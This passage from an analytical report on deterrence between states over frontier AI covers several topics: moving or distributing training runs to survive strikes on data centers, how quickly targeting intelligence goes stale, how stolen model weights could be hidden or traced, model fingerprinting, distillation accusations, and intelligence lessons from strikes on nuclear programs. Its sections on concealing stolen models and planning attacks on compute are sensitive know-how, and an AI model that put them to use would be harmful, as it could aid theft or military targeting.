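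Changing to another generation of chip from the same manufacturer is harder, but Google has shown that it can be practical. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model on two generations of its TPUs, which work at different speeds, in a single run, and that the model was as good as one trained on a single type.

Moving from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascends would be much harder. The two companies have different programming systems, so engineers would have to replace specialized code and check that the model still trained properly. They might also have to change how the model stores its numbers, since Rahman's list of hardware that supports 8-bit floating-point arithmetic includes the H100 but not the Ascend 910B or 910C. There seems to be no public account of anyone moving a frontier run from Nvidia to Ascend midway. The move would more plausibly take weeks or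 months than days, unless the developer had prepared for it.

National totals may therefore make China's computing power look more interchangeable than it is. ChinaTalk's total, for example, combines Ascends with several kinds of Nvidia chip. A developer that lost a cluster of smuggled Nvidia chips might have few good substitutes in China, even if the country had plenty of Ascends.

Finding idle chips may also be difficult, because companies don't buy expensive accelerators to leave them unused. If OpenAI still devotes most of its computing power to experiments, it could postpone some without customers noticing, though this would slow research on later models. Taking chips from inference would make the service slower or less available. Rented machines may be under contract to another customer, but a government that considered the run vital could presumably override the contract. It might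 need to persuade only a few companies, since five large cloud companies owned more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### Training at several sites at once

A run that already uses several sites may not have to move. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organization coordinates several distant sites, from decentralized training, in which many contributors pool their machines without a central coordinator. Distributed training is more relevant here because a great power's leading developers already control large data centers.

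Some developers have already trained models across several data centers. Kryś and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, but say that the distances between the sites are not public. Those distances matter because one attack could hit two buildings on the same campus. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

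Epoch AI calculated how widely developers could spread a training run with existing methods. Its hypothetical run uses 10 GW at 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber. The sites take about 4.8 seconds to process each batch of data, then have to combine their results. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and with enough capacity the whole exchange takes less than a quarter of a second. A 100-day run would therefore take at most 105 days. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of what the data centers would cost to build.

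These results are theoretical, and each link would need 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get enough power, because a distributed run has more points of failure and requires permits in more places. A government that feared an attack might accept those drawbacks, but it would have to build the network beforehand, and building unusually large fiber links between data centers would give its rival a valuable clue.

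Google's Decoupled DiLoCo needs much less network capacity because groups of chips train separately and exchange updates less often. Douillard says Google used it to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In other tests, researchers deliberately made whole groups of chips fail. The remaining groups kept training, and the failed ones rejoined when they came back online. Models trained this way averaged 64.1% in Google's benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

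An attack that destroyed one of four regions might affect such a run much as Google's simulated failures did. But Google was reporting on its own system, and a model with 12 billion weights is far below the frontier. The result shows that a run can be designed to survive losing a site, though it doesn't show that anyone has trained a frontier model that way.

Volunteers and start-ups have dispersed their runs further, but on a much smaller scale. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the largest such runs at 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thousandth of what frontier models needed. According to Rahman, the largest published run based on DiLoCo, the method that Google's system builds on, was Covenant-72B as of May 2026, with 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI calculates that these projects have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared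 with five-fold for frontier training. If both trends continued, the projects would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they will gather enough chips to do so this decade. A government that already has the chips wouldn't face that obstacle, so the size of these runs is a poor guide to what a state could do.

Their loss of efficiency is more informative. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one group of chips to eight had the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase costs the same again, 20 sites would need

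1.5^(log₈ 20) ≈ 1.8

times as much computation as one site. This is a much larger penalty than the 30% in Scher and Thiergart's illustration of a run split among 20 data centers. But the estimate applies to sites that exchange updates only occasionally. With Epoch AI's dedicated fiber network, the sites would combine their results after every batch, and the main cost would be up to 5% more time. A developer can therefore save on chips by spending more on the network.

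Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pre-training, because most of the machines only generate attempts at a task. The start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 groups of machines for its INTELLECT-2 model, and those generating attempts did four times as much computation as those updating the weights. If a frontier run had the same ratio, its largest cluster might be generating attempts while one a quarter of the size updated the weights. Destroying the large cluster would slow the run, but other machines used for inference could take over. If an attacker destroyed the small one, the company would need a checkpoint and a replacement much smaller than the large cluster.

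### How long does a target file stay accurate?

A record of a building's location stays accurate for years, and an estimate of its computing power stays accurate for perhaps a few months, but a report of which training run is inside could be out of date the next day. Suppose, for illustration, that the company has a 2% chance of moving the run each day. A report that was correct at first then has a 55% chance of still being correct after 30 days and a 30% chance after 60. Companies probably move large runs much less often than this in normal times, because every move wastes time. They would have the strongest reason to move one during a crisis, which is also when an attacker would be most likely to use the report.

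The attacker's goal determines how much of the rival's computing power it needs to know about. If it only wants to destroy a valuable cluster and cause some delay, it may need to know of only one site. To stop the run for good, it would have to know every cluster that could take over, in the rival's country or abroad, the type of chips in each, and where the checkpoints are.

*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's later review of the debate, lists distributed training and underground data centers among the ways the United States might continue after an attack. It also gives the counterargument that computing power is currently very centralized and relatively easy to destroy. Delaney estimates a chance of about 25% that Chinese threats or attacks will slow American AI development by at least six months. That is the product of three rough personal estimates: a 70% chance that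 China expects an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that it then acts, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. The result is not the probability that a strike would work.

The counterargument about centralization has become stronger in one respect, because a single data center can now hold a larger share of the world's AI computing power. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest data centers each held less than 2%. By late November 2026 Colossus 2 held about 7%, based on its 1.5 million H100-equivalents and a world total of 20.2 million. Losing a site that large to an attack would be serious, but more than 90% of the world's capacity would remain, most of it in the United States.

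Much of the remaining computing capacity would also be at sites the attacker might not know about. Epoch AI's directory is missing about 6 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 1.5 million in China. A run the size of Grok 4's uses 97,000 H100s, so the missing chips would be enough for about 60 such runs in the United States and 15 in China. These figures overstate the number of usable backups, since some of the chips are in small clusters or are the wrong type, and intelligence agencies have surely found sites that are not in the directory. But the rival could continue with just one suitable cluster that the attacker had missed.

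A reader defending MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states which value mutual vulnerability might agree to keep their computing power centralized. They could also tell each other how much they have, where it is and what they are using it for. This would make a target file much more reliable, but each state would have to help its rival compile it.

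## Could a state find out where a stolen model is kept?

If a rival's spies copied the weights of an American model, the US government might want to find the copy. Most of the methods that help find a training site would be useless, because a finished model can run on far fewer chips than a frontier training run needs.

Suppose the model has a trillion weights at one byte each. The file takes up one terabyte, which fits on an external disk the size of a phone. To run the model, the thief has to load the weights into the chips' memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an eight-chip server has 640 and two servers have 1,280, which leaves some room for the calculations. One server can be enough if it has newer chips with more memory. Two H100 servers draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as two electric cars charging at home. An ordinary office building could supply the power and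 remove the heat.

The thief also avoids most of the cost. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. Someone who has a model's weights needs only its architecture, which may be possible to work out from the weights, and enough computing power to run it. RAND estimated the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

Finding one copy wouldn't show where the others were, because a fast connection can send a terabyte to another city in minutes. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites a Meta model that leaked online in 2023 and a later one from the French company Mistral.

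### Uses that need more machines

A stolen copy becomes easier to notice as its holder uses it more. The table assumes that each running copy occupies two H100 servers and generates 5,000 tokens a second across all its users. Real speeds vary greatly with the model and the length of the prompts, so the table's figures are rough illustrations.

| Use of the stolen model | Servers | IT power |
|---|---|---|
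| One running copy | 2 | 20 kW |
| 10,000 intelligence analysts | 14 | 140 kW |
| 1,000 AI agents at once | 20 | 200 kW |
| Adjusting all the weights, at minimum | 22 | 220 kW |
| 50,000 AI agents at once | 1,000 | 10 MW |
| Public service with 20 million daily users | 1,000 | 10 MW |
| Further training with a tenth of Grok 4's computation, in 100 days | 1,200 | 12 MW |

Each analyst uses 100,000 tokens in the same eight-hour working day. An agent, which carries out a task on its own, generates 50 tokens a second around the clock. Each member of the public uses 5,000 tokens a day, and the operator keeps enough capacity for twice the average demand to cover busy hours. Adjusting all the weights takes at least 14 bytes of memory per weight, as in the earlier checkpoint example.

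The first four uses need less than a quarter of a megawatt, far below the 10 MW or so at which satellites can reliably detect a site. An intelligence service or a military hacking unit might want nothing beyond those uses. Only mass use or substantial further training would reach 10 MW.

Even 10 MW would be a weak clue. The copies don't need to exchange results, so the rival could run 500 of them at 50 sites of about 200 kW each. More likely, it would use a data center it already had. Ten megawatts is only 6% of the IT power that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's site in Horinger. Further training is easier to spot because its chips work best close together, but an analyst who found the cluster would still have to work out which model it was training.

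### Following the theft

Investigators would probably start with the laboratory's own network records. A site that sends its users a million tokens a second takes almost three days to send out a terabyte, so a terabyte of weights copied out in one night should stand out. RAND also considers the size of the weights an advantage in detecting theft. But AI Frontiers notes that someone with unthrottled access could easily copy the files, so detecting a theft this way depends largely on whether the company limited that access and kept good records.

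At best, those records show the first address outside the company. A competent intelligence service would presumably send the file to a rented or hacked server in a third country and move it on from there. Investigators would then need the records of every server the file passed through, either with the owner's help or by breaking in. If someone copies the file to a disk and unplugs it, network records won't show where it goes next.

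Some thefts might leave no network trail. Thiergart (2025) said in a talk, *Security*, that researchers sometimes still had weights on their own hardware and laptops, although she expected companies to confine them increasingly to data centers. An insider could carry such a copy out of the building.

There seems to be no public account of investigators tracing stolen frontier weights to a building abroad. In the Google case, American investigators identified Linwei Ding and obtained the files he had copied. This would be much harder if a foreign intelligence service had the files.

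A human source could reveal where the model is kept, but very few people need to know. If each has a one in a thousand chance of talking in a given year, as in the earlier example, the chance that at least one of ten people talks is about 1%. As more analysts use the model, more people know that the rival has it, but the number who know where it is grows less, because analysts can use it through software without seeing the servers. An attacker would have to recruit one of the few engineers who installed it, or hack their computers.

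### Recognizing a model from its outputs

If someone outside the rival's government can see the model's outputs, they may be able to recognize it, which researchers call fingerprinting. Fingerprinting is easier with access to the weights, but an investigator looking for a stolen copy will usually have only the outputs.

*AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) describes a program for identifying which of 27 candidate models is behind a service. The program sends the service a question in the service's own field, cuts the answer off partway, and has each candidate continue it. It then checks which continuation is most like the rest of the real answer. It also compares how the service and the candidates answer the original question and a follow-up. After three rounds, the program ranked the right model first in 80.6% of 216 cases, while random guessing would succeed in less than 4%. An earlier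 method from *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) scored 48.1% on the same test.

A stolen model would probably be harder to recognize than the models in these tests, because the thief might train it further, for example to remove its safety restrictions. When Li and colleagues tried two modified versions of a Llama model with six settings each, the program was right in eight of 12 cases. The 80.6% also applies only when the right model is on the list. If it might not be, the program has to reject weak matches, and a stricter cutoff makes it reject more correct ones too.

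An investigator who suspects that a particular model derives from a stolen one can test this by comparing the two models' answers. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates one such method on 13 original models and 149 suspects, some derived from the originals and others unrelated. The method sends the original and the suspect the same programming questions, then the same questions with letters swapped, and compares how each model's answers change. When the threshold was set to flag no more than 1% of unrelated models, the method identified 40.3% of the derived ones. A method that examines the models' internals identified 63.4% on the same benchmark.

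Suppose one of 100 online services runs the stolen model. The test has a 40% chance of flagging it, but will also flag about one innocent service on average. A flagged service therefore has only about a 29% chance of being the right one:

0.403 ÷ (0.403 + 99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.29

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports much better results with specially designed prompts. The method identified 88% to 97% of derived models from their outputs alone, with a false-positive rate of at most 0.6%. It also identified 64 of 70 models made by merging one of the originals with other models. But the tests covered derivatives of only two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, less than a hundredth of the trillion weights in the example above.

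A developer may be able to do better if it has kept a record of the order in which its model saw the training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the fact that models memorise recent training data better than older data. If a suspect model consistently assigns higher probability to the developer's later examples than to its earlier ones, it probably derives from the developer's model. The paper reports results for over 40 modified models with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the chance of such a strong pattern arising in an unrelated model was around one in 100 million or less.

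Kuditipudi and colleagues can also test text without querying the model that produced it. This could be valuable if a government keeps a stolen model for its own officials, because outsiders might see only an intercepted report or a phishing email. A few hundred tokens can be enough if the developer repeats the last part of its training, perhaps 1%, several times with the data in different orders. For a run the size of Grok 4's, each repetition would take about a day on 97,000 H100s. Another version of the test avoids retraining but needs several hundred thousand tokens.

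*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a way to identify a model from a single step of its output. Before choosing each token, a model calculates a probability for every token it could produce. These probabilities fit a high-dimensional ellipse that differs from model to model. In tests on open models, the right model was the closest match by several orders of magnitude. But the method requires the probabilities, which ordinary text doesn't include, and Finlayson and colleagues don't claim that the signature survives changes to the model.

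A match in behavior doesn't prove theft either. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained independently on similar data can resemble each other more than real derivatives do. A model trained on another model's answers could also resemble it without containing its weights. The test based on training order might not rule this out, because it checks whether a model is independent of the developer's training run, and a model trained on the outputs of the developer's model isn't entirely independent.

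Even a perfect match would show only that a copy exists and that someone is using it. The internet address that returns the answers may belong to a relay in another country. Timing the replies doesn't help much, because the delay includes the time the model takes to generate an answer. If the first word arrives after 200 milliseconds, the server could be up to 30,000 kilometers away given the speed of light, and everywhere on Earth is within that distance.

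### Accusations of copying through outputs

American companies and officials have repeatedly accused Chinese developers of copying American models by training their own on the models' answers, a technique called distillation. Distillation is common and often legitimate, and Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* notes that it doesn't require access to the original model's weights. Although these cases don't involve stolen weights, they are the best public evidence of how far an AI company can trace someone who copies its model.

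In early 2025, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that it had investigated DeepSeek and other companies, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. A year later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

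Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and other technical clues, and that other firms had seen some of the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests fit its public product plans. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

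This is fairly strong evidence about who was responsible, if Anthropic describes it accurately. But Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records, and it has a commercial interest in restricting Chinese competitors. It also didn't say in its post where any of the three companies kept the answers or trained on them. The requests came through commercial proxy services, one of which managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens at four bytes each, all 16 million exchanges would take up about 64 gigabytes, so a company could easily collect them in one city and train on them in another.

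Further accusations followed, including one from the White House in April (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026) and one from Anthropic in June against operators affiliated with Alibaba. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes an expert who attributes Anthropic's claim to anxiety about losing technological dominance. That explanation concerns Anthropic's motives and doesn't rebut the technical evidence.

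In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies, including the four that Anthropic had already linked to such campaigns. The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The Chinese government called the accusations unfounded. The agencies' support is significant, but they may have relied partly on the American companies' own records.

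The agencies also say that the developers use proxies called "transfer stations", which make requests harder to trace. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), operators remove identifying information from their requests, which could leave investigators without the clues that led Anthropic to individual researchers. The remaining warning signs, such as accounts that are active around the clock and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, can expose a campaign but don't show which company is behind it or where it is.

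Some developers may not need to send requests themselves. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign actors have bought records of other people's conversations with American models. The American company's own records would then lead to the original customers, who may not know who obtained their conversations.

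## What did intelligence get right and wrong in strikes on nuclear programs?

No government is known to have bombed a data center to stop a training run, so there is no direct record of how accurate the intelligence for such a strike would be. The nearest precedents are air strikes on nuclear programs. For some of these programs, historians, inspectors and official reviews have compared what the attackers believed with what was there. Such attacks are relatively rare, according to *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann's survey of cases in which countries bombed nuclear facilities or considered it. Four strikes are far too few to give a success rate, but they show which facts attackers tended to have and which they lacked.

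| Strike | Known beforehand | Main sources | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Site, design, supplier | Open contract, inspections | Iraq's intentions |
| Iraq, 1991 | Some of the sites | Declarations, satellite images | Much of the uranium enrichment |
| Al Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Site, design, stage of construction | Photographs from inside, satellite images | The rest of a weapons program |
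| Iran, 2025 | Main plants, amount of enriched uranium | Inspections, satellite images, spies | Where the uranium went |

### Osirak, 1981

Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad on June 7, 1981. France had sold Iraq the reactor, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, was inspecting the site. Israel therefore knew the reactor's location, type and builder, but it could not observe whether Iraq meant to use the reactor for bombs or what Iraq would do after losing it.

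Historians still disagree about what intelligence got right and wrong before Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, or highly enriched uranium. Skeptics of the raid argue that Osirak was poorly equipped to make plutonium for a weapon, and that Iraq would probably have lost its fuel supply if it had tried to make it illegally. If the skeptics are right, Israel correctly identified the building but overestimated the danger.

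In *Revisiting Osirak*, the political scientist Braut-Hegghammer uses several new Iraqi sources to assess the effects of the attack on Osirak. She finds that it triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The program was grossly inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a nuclear weapon.

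That route was uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. The Duelfer Report, the official American account of Iraq's weapons programs, likewise concluded that the loss of the reactor, and Iraq's failure to replace it, compelled the country to pursue "a more clandestine uranium enrichment program" by the mid-1980s, as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005). According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein committed to increasing the number of scientists and the funding tenfold at Tuwaitha, the research center where Osirak had stood. The article uses the raid as an example of what the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, in which a successful operation leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

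Iraq restarted its nuclear program after the 1981 strike, on a larger scale and in secret, and it took a war and years of inspections to stop it. *The Israel–Iran War*, from the BESA Center, an Israeli think tank, defends such strikes and treats Iraq and Syria as countries that did not manage to restart their programs after an attack. It describes Iran as unlikely to restart its own. Its account of Iraq is true in the sense that Iraq never completed a bomb.

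The raid's effect depends on what Saddam would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. If he would have sought a bomb anyway, the raid removed one route and probably delayed him. If he had not yet decided, the raid may have led him to seek one. Braut-Hegghammer found that there was no weapons program before the attack, which favors the second view, though Saddam might still have started one a few years later without the raid.

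The effect on intelligence is easier to judge. Before the raid, Iraq's most worrying project was a reactor with French contractors and international inspectors, and afterwards it was a secret program with neither. The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that a strike can push a program underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. It also says the evidence doesn't support the claim that strikes always achieve what the attacker wants, but that is a weak objection, since a government might be satisfied with a delay of several years.

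### Iraq, 1991

The secret program was still largely unknown when an American-led coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991. The Los Angeles Times' *The Images of War* estimated that the possible targets included three key nuclear arms sites. It also listed three nuclear power plants, although Iraq had none. Military planners knew more than the newspaper, but they too had underestimated Iraq's weapons research and production.

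That September, the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) gave a partial list of components that had been unknown before the war. Iraq had disclosed some of them, and IAEA and UN inspectors had uncovered others. The inspectors also knew of equipment they still hadn't found, including parts for calutrons, which use large electromagnets to enrich uranium, and foreign machine tools for making centrifuges, which enrich it by spinning. The Iraqis had stripped the machine tools out of buildings to keep them from the inspectors.

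During the war, the coalition's results had looked much better. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reports that planners had classified 21 sites as nuclear, biological or chemical facilities. According to damage assessments at the time, the coalition had destroyed 16 of them, or 76%. But that percentage covers only the sites on the planners' list. If the list contained half the relevant sites, the same 16 would be 38% of the total. An attacker can't calculate the share of all sites it has destroyed, because it doesn't know how many it failed to find.

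The bombing also missed several warehouses and burial sites that held nuclear material or equipment, according to a CIA review, Health.mil's *Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Radioactive Contamination*. Some were around Tuwaitha, which was a target. The planners either didn't know about these stores or thought them less important than the laboratories. After the war, the Iraqis moved some of the material and equipment to deceive inspectors.

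Iraq's declarations were little help. The ceasefire terms required it to list its weapons materials and their locations. On April 19, 1991, it declared that it had no prohibited nuclear materials. Eight days later it admitted to what the IAEA already knew about before the war, along with a peaceful research program at Tuwaitha. David Kay, one of the inspectors, says in the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* that "just about every detail" Iraq supplied after that was misleading.

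Iraq had been defeated and was legally obliged to let the inspectors in, yet they still needed months to piece the program together. The prewar inspections may even have been misleading, because they gave a fairly accurate picture of what Iraq had declared while the enrichment program went largely unnoticed. That program was expected to produce large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s.

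### Iraq's missing weapons, 2003

Twelve years later the United States made the opposite mistake. In October 2002 its intelligence agencies jointly estimated that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program and could assemble a device by the end of the decade. They also judged that Iraq had biological weapons and probably up to 500 metric tons of chemical ones. After the invasion, American investigators found no such stockpiles and no revived nuclear program. The surprise of 1991 had probably made analysts more willing to believe in weapons they couldn't see.

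One agency, the State Department's intelligence bureau, did better. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it judged the evidence inadequate to show that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. When asked how long Iraq would need to build a bomb, the bureau said it could not "project a timeline for the completion of activities it does not now see happening".

Satellite images had not settled the matter. They could confirm that a suspicious plant existed, but many of these sites could also have served civilian purposes. The National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, reproduces images of several of them. US intelligence had classified a plant at Abu Ghurayb as a biological warfare facility since 1988, while Iraq called it a baby milk factory. The CIA distrusted a castor oil plant at Fallujah partly because its complex had a history of chemical weapons work.

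Political leaders then left out much of the remaining doubt. According to a chronology by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, the Senate Intelligence Committee published a report on the prewar claims in 2008. A senator on the committee said the administration had presented intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted or even nonexistent".

### Al Kibar, 2007

The clearest public account of what a government knew before a strike concerns al Kibar, a site near the Euphrates in eastern Syria that Israel bombed on September 6, 2007. Seven months later, unnamed American officials presented the evidence to reporters in a *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). The officials were unusually candid about how much evidence they had for each conclusion, but their account was not neutral. They chose what to show, refused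 to discuss their sources, and said they understood Israel's decision.

The Americans took about six years to get from a suspicion to a target. Information they obtained in 2001, together with older reports that now made more sense, suggested that North Korean nuclear specialists had been in contact with senior Syrian officials since perhaps 1997. By 2003 analysts thought the cooperation was probably nuclear because of who was involved, but they didn't know what the two countries were building or where. In 2005 they learned of a joint project in the Dayr az Zawr region. They searched satellite images of the region and found a large building they couldn't identify.

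Knowing the region made the search much easier. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) estimates that a human analyst can review only about 100 square kilometers of high-resolution images a day. At that rate, one analyst would need 1,850 days to search all of Syria's 185,000 square kilometers. Searching Dayr az Zawr province, which covers about 33,000 square kilometers, would take one analyst 330 days, or a team of 11 about a month.

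From outside, the building had none of the features analysts expect of a reactor, such as a massive electricity supply, heavy ventilation or a visible cooling system. Syria had added thin walls and a light roof to disguise the building's shape, and pipes brought river water to an underground tank. Old images didn't help either, because the only good one showed the building already complete on the outside.

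In the spring of 2007 the United States obtained dozens of handheld photographs taken inside and outside the building over a period of time. They showed the steel lining of a reactor vessel and a pattern of tubes for fuel and control rods much like the one at Yongbyon, North Korea's plutonium reactor. Analysts then had to prove that the photographs came from the building in the satellite images. They compared windows, doors and holes in the walls, and traced a ventilation duct from an interior room to the window where it came out. This let them use the photographs to identify the building as a reactor and the satellite images to locate it.

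The satellite images also helped with timing. Syria finished the pipeline and pump house in early August. After that, the officials said, no construction visible by satellite remained before the reactor started up. They thought it could start at any time, though weeks or months of testing were likely. Israel attacked a month later, before Syria had loaded any fuel.

American officials had told President George W. Bush four things, and they graded each by the evidence for it:

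- The building was a nuclear reactor (high confidence).
- Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for years (high confidence).
- North Koreans were helping to build this reactor (medium confidence at the time of the strike).
- The reactor was meant to produce material for nuclear weapons (low confidence).

The officials reached the last judgment largely by elimination. The building had no power lines to carry electricity away, and Syria already had facilities better suited to research. The site also lacked the fuel tanks and turbines of an oil-fired power station, and it had no irrigation pipes. The officials could think of no reason to build it other than a weapons program. But they had not found a nearby plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel, or any other part of such a program. When a reporter objected that the project made no sense without an extraction plant,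 one of the officials agreed.

One official explained that "low confidence" described how much evidence the officials had, and that they still believed the conclusion. The distinction is sensible, but a president could easily mistake low confidence for low probability, or hear that the officials believed the conclusion and forget how little evidence they had. The officials said they had learned to separate evidence from assessment from previous experience, presumably including Iraq.

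The United States and Israel made different decisions based on the same evidence. American officials had considered combining diplomacy with a threat of force to have the reactor dismantled or permanently disabled. Israel saw the reactor as a threat to its existence and bombed it. The two governments disagreed about how much risk to accept, and better photographs would not have resolved that.

Syria's behavior after the strike supplied further evidence. Workers covered the ruins with tarpaulins, often worked at night, and blew up what remained on October 10. The demolition exposed heavy concrete structures where the photographs had suggested they would be. The White House (2008) said the cover-up had reinforced its confidence that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. But when a reporter asked at the briefing whether confidence in the weapons judgment had risen since the strike, an intelligence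 official said that it had not, but that Syria's conduct certainly hadn't weakened the case.

### Iran, 2025

Outsiders knew far more about Iran's program than they had about Syria's. The IAEA had inspected Iran's program for many years, and the agency's guidelines call for checking highly enriched uranium every month. Israel also had its own sources. Its agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. It killed several Iranian nuclear scientists at the start of its attack on June 13, 2025.

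The IAEA could therefore state the size of Iran's most dangerous stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram. When the attack began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% typical of weapons. If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs.

Observers probably saw some of the uranium being moved. The National's *Iran's uranium stockpile probably intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says* (2026) reports that the agency tracked a convoy that it thought was removing a substantial amount of uranium from the Fordow plant shortly before the war. On June 9, an Airbus satellite photographed a truck with 18 blue containers entering a tunnel at Isfahan, according to the Associated Press' *Iran's highly enriched uranium likely is at the Isfahan site* (2026). The containers probably held highly enriched uranium, but satellite images can't show what is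 inside them.

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has said that Isfahan held a little more than 200 kilograms of the stockpile, about 45%, at the last inspection. He has also said that most of the stockpile was there. Both statements can be true only if Iran brought in more after that inspection. At 44 kilograms per bomb, the amount the inspectors saw would be enough for four or five bombs. The rest, about 240 kilograms, would be enough for another five. Some of that may be at Natanz, and some may have been destroyed.

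The attack largely ended the monitoring that had produced these figures. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June, and on July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, according to the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. An agreement reached in Cairo that September set out terms for new inspections, but Iran declared it void on November 20.

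According to JNS's *IAEA chief warns Iran standoff over enriched uranium cannot go on indefinitely*, Grossi said at Davos in January 2026 that inspectors had returned to all 13 undamaged declared facilities but had not been able to enter Natanz, Fordow or Isfahan, where the uranium had been. If this continued, he said, he would eventually have to admit that he had no idea where the uranium was.

In March Grossi said it was a "widespread assumption" that the material was still in Isfahan, because nobody had seen movements that suggested a transfer. In April he called this the IAEA's "best estimate" and said inspectors couldn't check whether their seals were still in place. The reasoning is plausible because analysts were watching the tunnels closely, but it assumes they didn't miss a few trucks. *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) mentions satellite images of vehicles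 moving near the tunnels, and nobody outside Iran can say for sure what they carried.

The attackers may also have lost a chance to learn about another plant. On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment facility at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but the bombing started that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that 17 months later the agency still did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel network, which was among the targets. A one-day delay could have let inspectors into the plant, which they have never seen, though Iran might have called off the visit anyway and Israel may have known more than the agency did.

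Fighting resumed on February 28, 2026. Israel and the United States gave the nuclear program as one of their reasons, even though President Donald Trump had said the strikes eight months earlier had obliterated it. In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), little is likely to come of this, because Russia and China opposed the decision and can veto any action. Iran's ambassador said safe access to the bombed facilities was "materially impossible".

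On November 13 the IAEA reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Tabnak points out that this doesn't prove any material was diverted. In March the agency had said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program. On November 18 IAEA chief Grossi told the board that Iran had still provided no information about the material or the damaged sites. Iran says inspections can't resume until the United States lifts its military threat, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

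Before the strikes, the attackers knew how much uranium Iran had and where much of it was, but outsiders have since had to estimate both. Iran might have restricted inspections even without the attack, because the IAEA's board had found it in breach of its obligations the day before. But the bombing gave Iran a reason to keep inspectors out of the places they most needed to see.

### How far does the comparison hold?

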